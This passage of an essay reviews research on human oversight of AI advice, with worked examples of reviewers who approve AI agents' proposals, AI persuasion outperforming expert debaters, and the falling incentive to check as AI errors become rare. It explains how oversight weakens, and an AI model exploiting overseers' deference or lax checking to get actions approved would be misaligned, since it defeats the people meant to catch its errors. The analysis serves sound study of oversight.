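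Now an AI tells her for certain whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the possible benefit of treatment is too small to justify tests, so she does nothing. She nets 0.300, much more than before. But her decisions are also worth 0.300, about 18% less than before, because she no longer finds any of the mild cases that treatment would help. If the doctor bears the cost of testing and the patient bears the result, the patient is worse off on average.

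Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of harm. It depends on how the average payoff of the human's final action, after she has investigated as much as she finds worthwhile, varies with the belief she starts from. If this payoff is a convex function of her belief, no advice can make her decisions worse on average. If it isn't convex, some advice with only two possible messages will make them worse for some prior.

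With only two possible states, the function is always convex under the investigation costs they assume, so this kind of harm can't occur in the approval example, where an action is either safe or harmful. It can occur with three states, as in the medical example. Real proposals can also go wrong in several ways, and an AI that rules out the most alarming possibility might lead a reviewer to skip a check that would also have revealed a lesser fault.

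Chen and colleagues also show that more informative advice can be worse than less informative advice, and that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. They therefore recommend recording both what people decide and whether they still order tests, review records and verify answers after hearing from the AI.

### When the human cares who was right

So far, the human has cared only about the quality of the decision and the effort of reaching it. She might also care how she compares with the AI. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) assumes that, whatever she decides, she prefers the AI to have been wrong, because she has then outperformed it if she is right and can share the blame if she is wrong.

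Suppose a reviewer labels proposals as safe or harmful, and 60% of them are safe. The AI gives her an honest label that is right 80% of the time, and she also has an independent opinion. She gains 3 if she is right and the AI is wrong, gains 1 if both are right, and loses 1 if she is wrong.

The difficult case is when the AI labels a proposal "safe" and she thinks it is harmful. If her own opinion is right 75% of the time, the AI is right in two-thirds of these disagreements. Agreeing with it is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to her, and overruling it is worth the same, (1/3) × 3 − 2/3 = 1/3. If she is slightly less accurate than 75%, she defers to the AI in these cases. She then calls a proposal harmful only when her opinion and the AI's label are both "harmful", and about 81% of her labels are right. If she is slightly more accurate, she follows her own opinion every time, and only about 75% are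 right. A small gain in her accuracy makes the joint result worse, because it makes her confident enough to compete with the AI.

It can therefore be better to give the more accurate information to the AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the human 74%, their joint accuracy is 80.6%. If their accuracies are swapped, the human ignores the AI and their joint accuracy is 80%.

The same model can also produce too much deference. Suppose the reviewer is 80% accurate, gains nothing extra from outperforming the AI, and loses 3 if she is wrong when it was right. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, she copies it every time, even though her own opinion is better, and joint accuracy drops from about 81% to 75%. An employer could therefore make her more stubborn or more deferential by changing what happens to her after a disagreement. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite evidence from tennis that umpires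 dislike having an AI overrule them, which suggests that the fear of being wrong alone is real.

### When people give way too easily

The fact-checkers saw only a number, but an AI that can argue is much harder to resist, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

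The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length.

A listener who hears more relevant facts should change her mind more, so being persuaded doesn't necessarily mean deferring too much. The result is still worrying because the AI can argue for whichever side it is given. Bayes' rule limits how often a sender can persuade someone who knows how the sender chooses its evidence, as in the earlier case of the AI that designed its own safety test. But a person facing a rapid stream of claims may not have time to ask how the AI selected them.

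People may also stop paying attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant. As an AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers spend more of their effort checking correct output, so an organisation has to pay them more to keep checking. It may then accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

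Suppose a reviewer catches every harmful action if she checks each proposal properly, which takes effort worth 0.1 to her. The organisation can't see whether she checks, so it pays her only if nothing goes wrong. If a share ε of proposals is harmful, she still gets paid with probability 1 − ε when she approves everything unread. Checking is therefore worthwhile for her only if her pay is at least 0.1/ε per proposal.

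| Harmful proposals | Average loss a check prevents | Pay needed to motivate the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 5.00 |

Even when only 2% of proposals are harmful, a check prevents an average loss of 0.18 and takes 0.1 of effort. But the organisation would have to pay 5 to motivate the check, so it won't. In this example, it stops motivating checks once fewer than about 10.5% of proposals are harmful, although checking remains worth the effort down to about 1.1%. If the organisation could confirm each harmful proposal she caught, it could pay for those instead, and the average payment would stay at 0.1 per proposal.

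Bastani and Cachon find that organisations benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know which work to check. The fact-checking experiment supports this, because its best policy was to send people only the statements the AI was unsure about.

### Why both mistakes occur

The same person can both distrust an AI and defer to it. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated as completely uncertain. Showing them the AI's probabilities reduced the share of statements for which they consulted an outside source from 69% to 63%. They relied on the AI to decide how carefully to check, then gave too much weight to what they found. They were most overconfident when they hadn't used an outside source. In this experiment, checking less carefully did little harm to people's knowledge,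 except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

The form of the advice could explain part of the difference between the experiments. A probability such as 0.95 gives the human no reason to doubt her own view, and she may not see what it is based on. An argument can address her objections and give her new facts. She also needs a view of her own before she can doubt the AI's number. Fact-checkers could form one by searching the web and radiologists by reading the X-ray, but someone asked to approve a long piece of code may have to do a lot of work to form one.

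Feedback may matter too. The fact-checkers learned the truth after every statement, so they could see when the AI had been wrong. This happened about a quarter of the time, often enough to make looking for errors worthwhile. A reviewer whose AI fails once in a thousand cases gets little practice at spotting failures and little reward for trying. If the harm appears months later, or can't be traced to her decision, she may not learn that she missed anything.

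No experiment described here varied all these features within one task, so their relative importance is uncertain. But they suggest that people who oversee capable AI agents are more likely to defer than the fact-checking results imply. An agent can explain at length why an action is safe, its errors may be rare, and the overseer often has little evidence of her own. She is most likely to overweight her own judgment when she has already formed an opinion and the AI gives only a number that contradicts it.
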